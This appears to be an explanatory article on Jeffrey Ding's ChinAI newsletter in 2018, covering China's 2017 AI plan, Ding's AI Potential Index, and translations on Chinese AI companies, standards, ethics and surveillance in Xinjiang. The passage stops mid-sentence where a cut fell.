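# The ChinAI Newsletter in 2018: Jeffrey Ding's first year of translating Chinese writing on AI

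## How did ChinAI begin?

ChinAI is a weekly email newsletter in which Jeffrey Ding translates Chinese writing about artificial intelligence (AI) into English. An issue usually contains one full translation of an article, government white paper or blog post, with Ding's summary and a few links to other reading. Ding started it in the spring of 2018, while he was a graduate student at the University of Oxford. He is now an assistant professor of political science at George Washington University. The *ChinAI Newsletter* archive reached issue 360 in late May 2026.

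The newsletter grew out of Ding's job at the Governance of AI Program, which he joined in October 2017. The group worked on AI policy inside the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had founded at Oxford in 2005 to study humanity's long-term prospects and the risks to its survival. The group went by two names in 2018. FHI called it the "Governance of AI Program" when announcing Ding's report on Chinese AI strategy, *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018), and so did Ding in the newsletter. But the report's title page has "Centre for the Governance of AI", at least in the copy on FHI's website. The group kept the second name when it left Oxford in 2021 and became an independent nonprofit. FHI closed in April 2024.

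### The 2017 plan

Much of the interest that English speakers took in Chinese AI in early 2018 stemmed from the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 plan), which the State Council, China's cabinet, had released on 20 July 2017. The State Council described AI as a new focus of international competition and a new engine of economic growth. It expected AI to improve public services such as medicine and the courts, and to help the state maintain "social stability" by forecasting trouble and giving early warning of it. It also conceded that China lacked major original results in basic theory and core algorithms, as well as high-end chips, and had far fewer top researchers than it needed.

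The goals come in three stages, each with a monetary target for the "core" AI industry and a much larger one for related industries. The dollar figures below are Ding's conversions.

| By | Goal | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | Over RMB 150 billion (USD 22.5 billion) | Over RMB 1 trillion (USD 150.8 billion) |
| 2025 | Reach a world-leading level in some technologies and applications | Over RMB 400 billion (USD 60.3 billion) | Over RMB 5 trillion (USD 754 billion) |
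| 2030 | Become the world's primary AI innovation centre | Over RMB 1 trillion (USD 150.8 billion) | Over RMB 10 trillion (USD 1.5 trillion) |

Ding argued that these numbers refer to gross output, and that English-language reports had mistranslated them as "market size" or "industry scale". Gross output is everything an industry sells, both to final users and to other industries. If a chip maker sells a chip to a camera company, which then sells the finished camera to a city government, both sales are included, so the chip's value is counted twice. The targets therefore aren't comparable to GDP figures, which leave out intermediate sales like that of the chip, or to estimates of what customers spend on AI.

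The boundary between "core" and "related" is also "fuzzy", as Ding put it. Borrowing a definition from an earlier Chinese government plan, he counted general-purpose work such as deep learning research, chips and computer vision as core, and smart cars, wearable devices and robots as related. An official who wanted to report a target as met would have some room to move the boundary.

Along with the money, the State Council set a timetable for AI rules. It wanted ethical norms and regulations in some areas by 2020, the first AI laws and the ability to assess the security of AI systems by 2025, and a more complete legal framework by 2030. These goals drew less attention than its goal of leading the world in AI.

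Ding translated the plan's targets for his own report, but Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017) translated the full plan into English. They published *Full Translation* on 1 August 2017, twelve days after the State Council released the original. The four translators were Rogier Creemers of the Leiden Asia Centre, Graham Webster of Yale Law School, Paul Triolo of the consultancy Eurasia Group, and the analyst Elsa Kania. They worked with New America, a Washington think tank whose DigiChina project translates and analyses Chinese technology policy. Ding refers readers to their translation in his report.

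So an English reader in the autumn of 2017 could study the whole plan, and many people wrote about it, though not always well. In February 2018 New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) criticized "numerous unfounded reports" that China had already overtaken the United States in AI. It argued that private companies had started the boom and the government was taking advantage of it. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, the country's largest internet firms, had been investing in AI well before the plan. When the government named them to a "national team" for AI in November 2017, together with the speech recognition company iFlytek, it assigned each a field it was already working in. Anyone who wanted to understand Chinese AI would have to read about those companies, and the State Council's plan contained little about them.

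### From an internship to a weekly email

Ding was born in Shanghai and moved to Iowa City at age three, when his parents went to graduate school there. They sent him to Chinese school for three hours every weekend, and he later majored in Chinese at the University of Iowa. He then went to Oxford on a Rhodes Scholarship to study international relations.

About three years after starting the newsletter, Ding described its origins in an interview for McKinsey Global Institute's *Forward Thinking on China and artificial intelligence with Jeffrey Ding*. While he was doing his master's degree, the new AI governance group at Oxford advertised for interns, listing "Chinese language expertise preferred" among the qualifications. Ding applied, and the group took him on to write a report on China's AI development. During his research, he kept finding Chinese texts that few Western analysts had dealt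 with.

One of them was a 500-page book on AI strategy (the Tencent book) by Tencent's research institute and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Ding translated chapters and sections of it and emailed them to colleagues and peers, who liked them. He kept sending translations in a weekly email, and "eventually expanded it into a newsletter". The early issues are now in a public archive on Substack, a newsletter platform.

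In a footnote to the March 2018 report, Ding says that his translations from the Tencent book are "available upon request", which suggests that he was sharing them privately by email. The report and the first issues of the newsletter date from about the same month, so the newsletter was more a second outlet for the same reading than a sequel to the report. A weekly email has room for whole chapters of a 500-page book that a report can quote only briefly.

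Ding was a master's student when he started the newsletter, judging by his curriculum vitae. It lists an MPhil, a two-year master's degree, from 2016 to 2018, and he began a DPhil, Oxford's doctorate, later in 2018. An undated University of Oxford profile calls him a "DPhil researcher", so it must describe the later period. In the early issues Ding introduced himself as a "grad student" and as China lead for the Governance of AI Program, a senior-sounding title for someone who had arrived as an intern a few months before.

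### Dating the first issue

In *A 10,000-character treatise on China's Palantir?*, an update to ChinAI's tenth issue, Ding (2026) says that the original came out in May 2018. If issues came out weekly, the first appeared between 27 February and 29 March 2018.

Issue 14, *The Bostrom of China?*, narrows this down. In it, Ding told readers that he would be speaking "on Tuesday afternoon" at CogX, a London technology festival that ran on 11 and 12 June in 2018. The Tuesday was the 12th. If the issue went out in the few days before that, thirteen weeks earlier is roughly 7 to 12 March, so the first issue probably appeared shortly before the middle of March 2018.

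The count assumes that Ding never missed a week, but he certainly missed some over the whole year. The China Project's *Hype and reality in Chinese artificial intelligence* (2019) put the total at 48 issues on 10 April 2019, when an unbroken run from mid-March 2018 would have produced about 57. Any week he skipped before June would push the start back, perhaps into February. He may also have numbered some of the emails he sent to colleagues before he opened the list to the public, in which case issue 1 came before the public newsletter. Ding's anniversary posts roughly fit a spring start. He wrote up the lessons of his first year in April 2019 and published "Year 8 of ChinAI" on 6 April 2026.

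### What an early issue looked like

The early issues were short and informal. Ding opened with a standing note that these were his weekly translations of writings on AI policy and strategy "from Chinese thinkers", and asked people to pass on the subscription link "if you think this stuff is cool". The week's translation, or sometimes two, followed. The email only summarized it, with the main claims in a few bullet points and some remarks by Ding on who the author was or why the piece mattered. The full text was in a linked Google Doc, where readers could leave comments.

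In issue 11, *Companies involved in expanding China's public security apparatus in Xinjiang*, Ding summarised two articles from a trade fair and pointed out that both used the official slogan "long-term peace and stability", giving the Chinese characters so that readers could recognise it elsewhere. He also referred readers to a human rights group's account of Xinjiang, and conceded that it is hard to tell from outside what happens at such fairs. Issue 14 was a single long essay by a philosopher he had not heard of until a friend sent it to him. He asked a professor of political philosophy how people in China regarded the author, and printed the answer. The check was light, but it addressed a real problem for English readers, who cannot tell from a translation alone whether an unknown Chinese author is a major figure or a crank.

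Each issue ended with three or four links to podcasts, news stories and events. Ding then thanked everyone who had commented on the translations and said that the "idea is to build up a community of people interested in this stuff". He gave his university email address and his Twitter handle.

Readers' comments were useful because Ding, a graduate student, was translating alone, quickly and without an editor, on subjects from chip design to moral philosophy. In Ding (2019), *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019*, he recalled that severe neck pain in 2018 had made him see that he "couldn't churn out 10,000 word translations every week anymore". By then, the community he had asked for in the sign-off was contributing translations and analysis.

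### The language asymmetry

Ding says he did all this work because Chinese readers follow English-language work on AI far better than English readers follow Chinese work, an imbalance he calls a language asymmetry. It is the first lesson in Ding (2019), *What I learned from a year of translating Chinese articles about AI*. When DeepMind or OpenAI announced a breakthrough, or the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li published an opinion piece, Chinese outlets translated and analysed it within a day or two. They did the same for *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report on how criminals and governments might misuse the technology.

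Ding offered two explanations. Most Chinese researchers can read English, as he wrote in a piece for *MIT Technology Review* that The China Project quoted. China also has many technology outlets, such as Xinzhiyuan, Leiphone and Jiqizhixin, that compete to cover foreign news. But few people working on AI in Britain or America could read Chinese, and no comparable group of publications was translating Chinese articles for them.

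Ding was not the first to notice the asymmetry. According to TechNode's *China Tech Talk 76 US vs China AI asymmetries with Jeffrey Ding* (2019), Andrew Ng, a former chief scientist at Baidu, had made the same point in an interview years earlier. Nor is it quite certain that the asymmetry was Ding's motive at the start. The summary of FYI Podcast's *Artificial Intelligence in China with Jeffrey Ding* (2019) presents it that way, but he gave McKinsey a more accidental account, in which he translated some chapters, got encouraging replies and made a habit of it. The two accounts are compatible, because he had run into the asymmetry when he found that few Western analysts had worked through the Tencent book, and he may have named it only later.

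Ding supports the claim with examples and his own experience, but doesn't count how much is translated in each direction. The examples are persuasive about speed but show less about understanding, because a translation that appears within two days may still be poor or go unread. The claim also applies less to technical research and the most important state documents. Chinese scientists publish much of their research in English, often with foreign co-authors, so English readers already had access to it. DigiChina translated the 2017 plan in twelve days, and by February 2018 it had also translated the industry ministry's three-year plan for carrying it out. The gap was widest in the kinds of writing Ding chose: trade press, company analysis, think-tank books and scholars' essays, where Chinese people argued with each other about AI.

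In *China's Lockheed Martin, Where Art Thou?*, a ChinAI issue from spring 2020, Ding restated the newsletter's "original vision" that on many questions the people who know most are Chinese, and they are already sharing what they know publicly, in Chinese. He credited DigiChina and the website China Digital Times with working on that principle before him. He also proposed the "Ding Dare", a test in which anyone who claims to be an expert on some aspect of China should be able to name five public accounts on the subject that they follow regularly on WeChat, the Chinese messaging and publishing app.

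## What did the March 2018 report say about China's AI plan?

In the March 2018 report, Ding treats the 2017 plan as one part of a larger and less orderly effort. He drew on his own translations of Chinese texts, statistics on the AI industries of China and other countries, and conversations with people who had advised Chinese companies and institutions. Most of the works he cites are in English, many of them news stories, so the translations are a small part of the evidence, though they matter a good deal at a few points. In a 2019 interview for the *AI Alignment Podcast* of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, Ding called the report "very much just a descriptive paper", written when he was new to the field.

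The report has four parts, and in each Ding sets out to correct one "myth".

| Part | Subject | Myth |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Earlier Chinese plans and other countries' strategies | China's AI planning started with the 2017 plan |
| Components | How the government and companies promote AI | China's approach is top-down and monolithic |
| Capabilities | China's strength compared with that of the United States | China is winning the AI arms race |
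| Consequences | Ethics, military use, the economy and social control | People in China hardly discuss AI ethics and safety |

### Planning before 2017

The first myth is false because there were earlier plans. In May 2016 four government agencies issued a three-year plan for AI as part of "Internet Plus", a programme for bringing internet technology into older industries. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, has an English version, *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*. The agencies already wanted shared training data, home-grown chips, driverless cars and smarter security cameras, and they wanted China to reach "international parity" by 2018. The State Council's later, better-known plan was less ambitious on this point, since it set a 2020 deadline for much the same goal.

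Ding lists several other precedents. A 2016 five-year plan for emerging industries ranked AI sixth among 69 tasks for the central government. In February 2017 the government added AI to its "megaprojects", large research programmes that are usually well funded. The megaproject format dates from a 2006 national science plan. The city of Tianjin announced a USD 5 billion AI fund a month before the State Council published its 2017 AI plan. In Ding's view, the 2017 plan added a clear signal that AI had become a national priority.

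Ding traces the change of mood partly to March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, a champion of the board game Go. Two professors who advised on the 2017 plan called this a "Sputnik moment". But Ding later pointed out to McKinsey Global Institute that two of China's leading facial recognition companies, Megvii and Yitu, started in 2011 and 2012, years before the match.

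The Tencent book gave Ding a Chinese view of other countries' AI strategies, which official plans could not. Its chapter "Top-level Plans" gave each competitor a heading. The heading for the United States was "defend the lead", and the chapter called the country "undoubtedly the forerunner" in AI research. The European Union was "ambitious", with a ten-year project to study the human brain and a robotics programme called SPARC. Japan was the "robot superpower". Britain was "unwilling to fall behind" and considered itself a leader in ethical standards for robots and AI. China's heading was "from 'running after' to 'setting the pace'", and the chapter conceded that the United States and Canada had published national strategies first.

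Researchers at one of China's largest internet companies and at a ministry's think tank judged that the United States was ahead in AI and planned to catch up. Ding saw other signs that Chinese officials looked to the United States as a guide. Some analysts had found similarities between the 2017 plan and three AI reports from the Obama administration. Ding considered whether American policy might therefore shape Chinese policy, but warned in a footnote about "mirror-imaging", the mistake of assuming that the other side interprets events as you would.

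### How ambitious was the 2020 target?

To judge the plan's targets, Ding used figures from iiMedia, a Chinese market research firm, which put the AI industry's gross output at RMB 10 billion in 2016 and about RMB 15 billion in 2017. The 2020 target of RMB 150 billion therefore meant a tenfold rise in three years.

That works out to growth of about 115% a year. iiMedia expected 50% in 2017, and at that rate the industry would have reached only about RMB 51 billion by 2020, a third of the target. After the first three years, the plan needed growth of only 20% to 22% a year.

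However, the baseline is uncertain. iiMedia published its report in April 2017, so its figure for that year was a forecast. Ding also acknowledges that he is assuming the State Council had a similar estimate in mind. The 2016 Internet Plus plan gives some reason to doubt this. In it, the agencies aimed for an AI market "measured at the 100-billion level" by 2018, which would have been a strange goal for an industry about to produce RMB 15 billion. They were presumably counting much more than iiMedia did. If the State Council's baseline was RMB 50 billion, for example, its 2020 target required the industry to triple, growing about 44% a year, which is slower than the growth iiMedia was forecasting.

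### Rival ministries

Ding used official documents to trace a contest over who would run AI policy, which challenged the idea of a single plan directed from the top. The 2006 science plan had also been contested. While it was being drafted, bureaucrats pushed for megaprojects, and prominent Chinese scientists objected so strongly that they published their criticisms in a special issue of *Nature*.

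The Internet Plus plan gave four bodies responsibility for AI: the National Development and Reform Commission (the main economic planning agency), the Ministry of Science and Technology, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and the Cyberspace Administration. According to the CSET translation, they were to coordinate through a joint conference of ministries. A year later, the State Council called for an office under the Ministry of Science and Technology to carry out the 2017 plan and, by Ding's reading, did not mention the other three bodies. A researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, saw this as the science ministry claiming AI policy for itself.

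If so, the victory was brief. The office opened in November 2017 with fifteen agencies involved, and the announcement named the economic planners alongside the science ministry. In December the industry ministry issued its own action plan, after convening thirty leading companies to help choose the indicators.

Ding infers the rivalry between ministries from which agencies each document names. That is decent evidence that several ministries wanted a part in AI, but weaker evidence that they fought over it, since fifteen agencies might be a normal number for a policy that covers hospitals, factories and courts. Ding claims only "some evidence" of infighting.

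Companies' own investment is a better argument against seeing China's AI effort as monolithic. Alibaba announced in October 2017 that it would invest USD 15 billion in research, including AI. Ding contrasts this with biotechnology, an earlier state priority, where even a leading company was far smaller. The genomics firm BGI raised USD 81 million when it went public, about one three-hundredth of what Alibaba had raised in its own public offering.

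The government was divided, but it still had ways to put pressure on these companies. More than 35 technology firms had set up Communist Party committees, and officials were discussing taking 1% stakes with board seats. State-backed investment funds aimed to raise RMB 3.3 trillion in 2016, while private funds raised RMB 2.2 trillion. However, none of the 911 state-backed funds had yet sold an investment successfully.

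Ding told the Future of Life Institute in 2019 that he had "probably overemphasized" government policies and should have looked more closely at local governments and lesser-known firms. In a later interview with the McKinsey Global Institute, he said that local and provincial governments account for more than half of public spending on science and technology. He gave the examples of Hefei, an inland city that specialised in speech recognition by building on iFlytek and a strong local university, and Hangzhou, which built a broader AI industry around Alibaba.

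### The AI Potential Index

In response to the claim that China was winning, Ding created the AI Potential Index (AIPI), which estimates a country's share of the world's AI capabilities on a scale from 0 to 100. He divided those capabilities into four "drivers" (hardware, data, research and algorithms, and the commercial sector) and used statistics as proxies for each. He averaged the statistics within each driver, then averaged the four drivers with equal weight.

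| Driver | Proxies, as shares of the world total (China / US) | China | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production, 2015 (4% / 50%); financing for makers of FPGAs, a type of reprogrammable chip, 2017 (7.6% / 42.4%) | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | Mobile phone users, 2016 (20.0% / 5.5%) | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research and algorithms | AI experts (13.1% / 26.2%); presentations at AAAI, a leading AI conference, 2015 (20.5% / 48.4%) | 16.8 | 37.3 |
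| Commercial sector | AI companies, 2017 (23% / 42%); investment in AI companies, 2012–2016 (6.6% / 43.4%); funding for AI start-ups, 2017 (48% / 38%) | 25.9 | 41.1 |
| AIPI | Average of the four drivers | 17 | 33 |

China therefore had about half the capabilities of the United States, and led only in data. Qi Lu, then Baidu's chief operating officer, thought that data would eventually outweigh the other drivers. Ding concluded from the index that data would need over four times the weight of each other driver for China to match the United States.

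The calculation is short. Give data a weight of *w* and each of the other drivers a weight of 1, and set the two totals equal:

20*w* + 5.8 + 16.8 + 25.9 = 5.5*w* + 46.2 + 37.3 + 41.1

This simplifies to 14.5*w* = 76.1, so *w* is about 5.2. Ding took a more roundabout route, multiplying the data score by a factor *x*, dividing the other scores by *x*, and finding that *x* was about 2.29. He reasoned that more than doubling one side and more than halving the other makes a ratio of "over four". The actual ratio is *x* squared, or about 5.2. "Over four" is true but too generous to China, because at a weight of exactly four the United States would still lead by 21 to 18. At 5.2, data would make up almost two thirds of the index.

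The data score measures mobile phone users, and few people would give those that much weight. Ding had found forecasts of China's share of the world's data but none for the United States, so he used phone users instead. The American figure of 416.7 million is larger than the country's population, so it must count subscriptions. The two percentages also imply different world totals, about 7.0 billion for China's and 7.6 billion for America's. Using the same total for both would raise the necessary weight to between 5.4 and 5.9.

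A count of phone users also leaves out what their data can be used for. As Ding later told McKinsey Global Institute, having the most phone users doesn't help with driverless cars. The count also excludes the data that American companies collect from users abroad.

China's hardware score is probably too high in one respect, because Ding's proxies include no separate measure for graphics processors (GPUs). He describes GPUs as the best chips for training AI, and none of China's ten leading chip companies specialised in them. However, Chinese companies could buy American GPUs, so China's small share of production understates the computing power its researchers could use.

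The commercial score depends heavily on the year. Using only investment from 2012 to 2016 would lower China's AIPI to 12, against 33 for the United States. Using only start-up funding in 2017, when China overtook America, would give 23 and 32. Leaving data out of the index gives 16 and 42. The United States leads in every case, but China's score could be anything from under two fifths to about seven tenths of the American score, rather than half.

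Averaging the drivers is also a problem because it lets plenty of one make up for a shortage of another, even though a company with huge amounts of data and no chips cannot train a model. Ding notes that the drivers affect each other and that AI experts disagreed about their relative importance, but the index cannot account for this.

Ding acknowledged many of the AIPI's limits. He called it a "first-cut" estimate, asked readers to pay more attention to relative sizes than to exact numbers, and said that some things, such as exceptional research talent, cannot be quantified. As a rough estimate, it was a useful reply to people who said that China was ahead without specifying in which areas.

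### From one number to several

A single score, like the arms-race talk it was meant to counter, treats AI as one thing that a country can have more or less of. Ding moved away from this view, and in the Future of Life Institute interview he agreed that the arms race belonged on his list of myths. Britain and France could count each other's ironclad warships in the nineteenth century, but there is nothing comparable to count in AI.

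By then he had also changed how he compared the two countries. On 7 June 2019 he testified before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. *Syllabus*, a reading list on AI in China (Ding, Fischer and colleagues, 2020), describes the testimony as a response to the "AI abstraction problem". Ding compared what each country put into AI research and got out of it. He made separate comparisons of the layers of the industry, from basic software tools to finished applications, and of particular fields such as computer vision and language processing.

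The leading country varied by field. In his summary of the testimony for the Future of Life Institute, Ding wrote that China published 900 facial recognition patents in 2017, while American applicants filed fewer than 150. He thought demand for surveillance might partly explain this. He considered the American companies Waymo and Cruise far ahead in driverless cars. Between 2003 and 2015, the United States also had more than seven times as many military patents that mentioned "autonomous" or "unmanned" systems. Ding concluded that China was not poised to overtake the United States, which kept its advantage in research quality, basic tools and several key fields. The United States was also ahead on the AIPI, but the testimony gives much more detail about which fields each country led.

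In late 2026 the strongest publicly available models are still American, and the best Chinese ones are some months behind. That lag cannot confirm or refute the 17 and 33 in Ding's index, because those figures represent shares of world capabilities. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after an AI conference in Shanghai, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) track Chinese progress separately in computing power, data and commercial use, which is closer to Ding's 2019 method than to his index.

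### Ethics and "controlling spells"

Ding's best evidence against the fourth myth, that people in China hardly discuss AI ethics and safety, was the Tencent book. It has a chapter on the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 guidelines from a January 2017 conference in California. Ding reports that the book examines the principles in detail and calls for "strong regulations" and "controlling spells" for AI.

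The translator's notes in Tencent Research Institute's *23 "Strong Regulations" for AI* (2021), the chapter's published English version, explain both phrases. The "controlling spell" comes from the Chinese novel *Journey to the West*, in which a monk uses a band-tightening spell to control the powerful and unruly Monkey King. "Strong regulations" could also mean "military regulations" or "army rules", but here it only suggests strictness.

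The number in the chapter's title matches the number of Asilomar principles, so "strong regulations" may well refer to those principles, which are voluntary. In that case, Ding's summary sounds more like a demand for new laws than the original did. The chapter still treats the danger as serious, and opens with Alan Turing's remark that even machines we could switch off should leave us "greatly humbled".

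The authors were also close to policymaking. Tencent Research Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the English edition of the whole book, lists four editors, including a law research centre that advises government departments on legislation. But neither the centre nor Tencent could make commitments on behalf of the State Council.

There was also disagreement. At a November 2017 seminar that doubled as the book's launch, Shen Weixing, dean of Tsinghua University's law school, said people should embrace AI rather than worry about it excessively. Li Guobin, who led a communications law institute in Beijing, wanted scholars to deal with the legal problems before they arose. This is good evidence of a debate, but it doesn't show how many people took part or whether officials listened.

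Ding also gives figures that suggest the opposite. Andrew Ng, then at Baidu, was the only one of more than 150 people at the Asilomar conference who worked at a Chinese institution. Of 3,462 AI and robotics researchers who signed an open letter against autonomous weapons, three worked at Chinese institutions, all at the same university in Hong Kong. But these figures measure Chinese institutions' participation in discussions that Western organisations set up, and would not include a debate held in Chinese.

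The Tencent book's authors were concerned with safety, but they also wanted China to lead in AI ethics and legislation. Ding connects this with China's ambition to write international technical standards. A new international committee on AI standards had just chosen a Huawei director as its chair and Beijing for its first meeting, both after hard bargaining. By 2025 China had a network of institutions, CnAISDA, to represent it abroad on AI safety, although Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that it did not appear set up to test advanced models itself.

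## What did ChinAI translate in its first year?

In ChinAI's first year, Ding translated trade-press reports, white papers, magazine features and a philosopher's essay, as well as the Tencent book. The table lists eight of the issues.

| Issue | Date | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | May 2018 | MiningLamp, a data company nicknamed "China's Palantir" |
| 11 | May 2018 | Companies at a security fair in Xinjiang |
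| 14 | June 2018 | Zhao Tingyang on superintelligence |
| 22 | 6 August 2018 | A white paper on open-source AI software |
| 29 | 22 September 2018 | AI start-ups and the policing of Xinjiang |
| 37 (probably) | November or early December 2018 | Microsoft Research Asia at 20 |
| 44 | 21 January 2019 | Future police uses of AI |
| 47 | 25 March 2019 | A data leak at SenseNets, a facial recognition company |

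*Artificial Intelligence and China* (Ding, Fischer and colleagues, 2020) gives exact dates for four of these issues. Counting back 21 weeks from issue 22 gives 12 March 2018 for the first issue, close to the estimate from issue 14. The dates also show that Ding slowed down, from 15 issues in the 17 weeks after issue 29 to three in the nine weeks after issue 44.

### Official policy

Few of the translations covered documents implementing the 2017 plan, and the most substantial one appeared on DigiChina rather than in ChinAI. In *Excerpts from China's 'White Paper on Artificial Intelligence Standardization'*, Ding (2018) translated parts of a paper that the China Electronic Standardization Institute, a body under the industry ministry, wrote with more than 30 companies and academic organisations. The Chinese original came out in January 2018 and Ding's version on 20 June.

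The white paper drew a direct link to the 2017 plan, quoting the State Council's call for standards on interoperability, cybersecurity and privacy, and its wish for industry associations to write standards for driverless cars and service robots.

A companion article, *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table* (Ding, Triolo and Sacks, 2018), explained why the government cared about standards. It described domestic standards as close to regulation, because auditors can check companies against them even when they aren't formally binding. International standards can also earn companies money. If a 5G standard includes a technique that one company has patented, other companies that build equipment to the standard pay it royalties. Chinese officials also felt that they had missed the chance to help write the rules of the global internet, and did not want to miss the same chance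 with AI.

The three writers worried that Chinese influence would favour government-run technical bodies over independent civil society groups. To show how much standards mattered to the State Council, they counted 24 uses of the Chinese word for "standards" in its 2017 plan, compared with 26 of the word for "policy". This is a crude measure because a government can mention standards often and do little about them.

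Parts of the white paper resemble Western reports on AI safety. It argued that older methods of control may not work for AI, because anyone with the right skills can build an AI product, while nuclear technology needs expensive infrastructure. It also called for designers to give AI systems goals that match the interests and morals of most people. In one example, a university trains an admissions algorithm on past decisions that discriminated by gender, and the algorithm makes the bias worse with each repetition.

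On privacy, they argued that consent is not enough, because an AI system can work out facts people never agreed to disclose, including facts about their friends and relatives. They also warned that government departments might misuse citizens' data. This was a notable warning from a body under a ministry, although they asked only for "sufficient attention" to the danger.

Issue 22 of ChinAI contained excerpts from the white paper on open-source software. The newsletter also ran part of a lecture to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, in which Tan (2018), a professor of computer vision, discussed the development of AI and its social impact. DigiChina published the completed translation, by Cameron Hickert and Ding, on 29 November as *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*. It let English readers see what Chinese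 lawmakers were hearing about AI, though the lecture didn't carry out the 2017 plan.

The reading list by Ding and colleagues suggests a division of labour between DigiChina and ChinAI. Of the seven entries in its section on official documents, four are DigiChina translations and one is a ChinAI issue. With DigiChina already translating official documents, Ding could spend more time on companies.

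### What companies were doing

According to Ding's one-year essay, Li Guofei, a well-regarded writer among Chinese investors, interviewed people inside Tencent and found that its algorithms "still give a very imprecise profile of users" because departments treated customer data as their "private property". For example, the department responsible for WeChat's advertising algorithms had no access to the WeChat team's data. Li also described the engineers working solely on better algorithms as "pitifully few". His account contrasted with one headline of the time, which had China's technology giants "spending more on AI than Silicon Valley".

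Li's account raises a further doubt about the phone-user count behind China's data score in the AI Potential Index, because a company can have a huge number of users and still be unable to combine its data on them. But "pitifully few" is imprecise, and insiders who talk to an investment writer may have grievances.

A writer for Huxiu, a Chinese platform for technology news and commentary, went further in "Only Baidu and Huawei are Really Doing AI". The writer argued that Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei had promoted a top-heavy industry, in which few companies made the chips and deep learning frameworks (the software engineers use to build and train models) that everyone else's products depend on. The title is harsher than this argument because it implies that a start-up with excellent facial recognition isn't really doing AI unless it also makes those underlying technologies.

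Ding also translated an article about Microsoft Research Asia, an American laboratory in Beijing, for its 20th anniversary. The translation is probably in issue 37. *LLMs summarize China's 2023 in one word*, a later piece by Ding, links to that issue beside a news story about Microsoft's AI lab in China. The dates also fit, since the lab opened on 5 November 1998 and, at Ding's pace that autumn, issue 37 would have come out in the second half of November 2018 or soon after.

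According to the anniversary article, the lab had trained more than 4,800 Chinese interns, and "more than 500 of them", about one in ten, now worked at large companies such as Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba. But two years earlier, *The Whampoa Academy of China's Internet* (Wang, 2016), a magazine profile that Ding also translated, had used the same figure of 500 for everyone who had left the lab. The anniversary article may have repeated the old number and applied it to the wrong group. Microsoft also stood to benefit from such figures. Its own *Growing a generation of computer scientists* credited the lab with having "cultivated a generation of computer scientists and engineers".

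Wang's title compares the lab to the military academy that trained many of China's commanders in the 1920s. Bill Gates had chosen Kai-Fu Lee, a speech recognition scientist, to set up the lab with USD 80 million. It had six members when it opened, and more than 300 guests attended the opening. Before 2000, Chinese researchers published fewer than 15 papers a year at the conferences of the ACM, the leading international computing society, under 0.5% of the total. Lee persuaded Chinese scientists to leave good jobs in the United States, sometimes over their families' objections. By 2016 the lab's alumni included the presidents of Baidu and Xiaomi. Zhang Hongjiang, the first person to work on face detection at the lab, told Lee at an event that everyone at the facial recognition companies had some connection with him.

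ChinAI also published an informal translation of an October 2018 *GQ China* feature about the workshops where people label training data for a living.

### Surveillance

The police were major customers of Chinese AI companies, and at least five first-year issues touched on surveillance. In issue 10, Ding looked at MiningLamp, a Beijing company that sold data analysis to public security departments. Its nickname refers to Palantir, an American company whose first customers were nearly all military, intelligence and police agencies. The Chinese government later named MiningLamp a national AI champion. The company's founder, Wu Minghui, said in the South China Morning Post's *Chinese data mining firm MiningLamp, now a national AI champion* that police in more than 60 cities and regions were solving cases with its software every day. But Wu was selling the software, and he did not say how many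 of those cases the police would have solved without it.

Ding returned to MiningLamp in March 2026 with a translation of a long essay by Zhang Jiamin of Leiphone, a technology outlet. Several Chinese companies were still trying to become China's Palantir but remained far behind it, more because of their customers than their algorithms. Palantir sends engineers to work alongside its clients, learn what they need and turn the lessons into a standard product. Zhang Chi, an industry veteran, said that no Chinese enterprise would sign a billion-dollar contract for that kind of work. Li Menglin, a vice president at MiningLamp, said that its staff have to start by figuring out how a client's old systems work.

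Li also found it "almost unimaginable" that a Chinese company's employees would serve as officers in the armed forces, as he said Palantir's did in the United States. Ding thought this undercut the assumption that China's policy of "military-civil fusion" gives companies like MiningLamp an easy route into the army. The 2018 nickname turned out to describe an ambition, but the 2026 essay is less useful for judging MiningLamp's police work, because the obstacles it describes mostly concern businesses and the military.

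Both articles in Issue 11 came from an August 2017 security fair in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, where the government was building up surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslims. The issue is harder to assess because companies go to such fairs to sell things, so some of the claims deserve more trust than others.

| | What the articles establish | What they only advertise |
|---|---|---|
| Megvii, a facial recognition company | The fair announced it as an official technical support unit of a police video laboratory in Xinjiang | That its technology was helping to bring "long-term peace and stability" |
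| Bitmain, a maker of chips for bitcoin mining and AI | One of its directors publicly linked the company to the government's security aims in Xinjiang | That its new chip could compete with Google's, or that the police would buy it |
| The fair | The regional police held a forum there on AI and video data | That it would lead to exports to Central Asia |

Ding wrote cautiously in issue 11 that Megvii was "apparently" a support unit. By September 2018 he was using "Complicit" in the title of issue 29. In the one-year essay he wrote that Megvii and SenseTime, another facial recognition company, "are involved in China's efforts to securitize Xinjiang". The announcement is good evidence that Megvii had a relationship with the Xinjiang police, but it doesn't show what the company's software did there.

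Newlines Institute's *The Global Implications of "Re-education" Technologies in Northwest China* also needed a correction, which stated that SenseTime, rather than Megvii, had openly admitted that its software was in use in Xinjiang.

Ding did not want readers to exaggerate the technology either. In the one-year essay, he noted that weaknesses in facial recognition, the cost of cameras and a lack of computing power limited continuous, real-time tracking of people.

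### Ethics and long-term risk

Ding gave the whole of issue 14 to an essay by Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Zhao had four near-term worries about AI:

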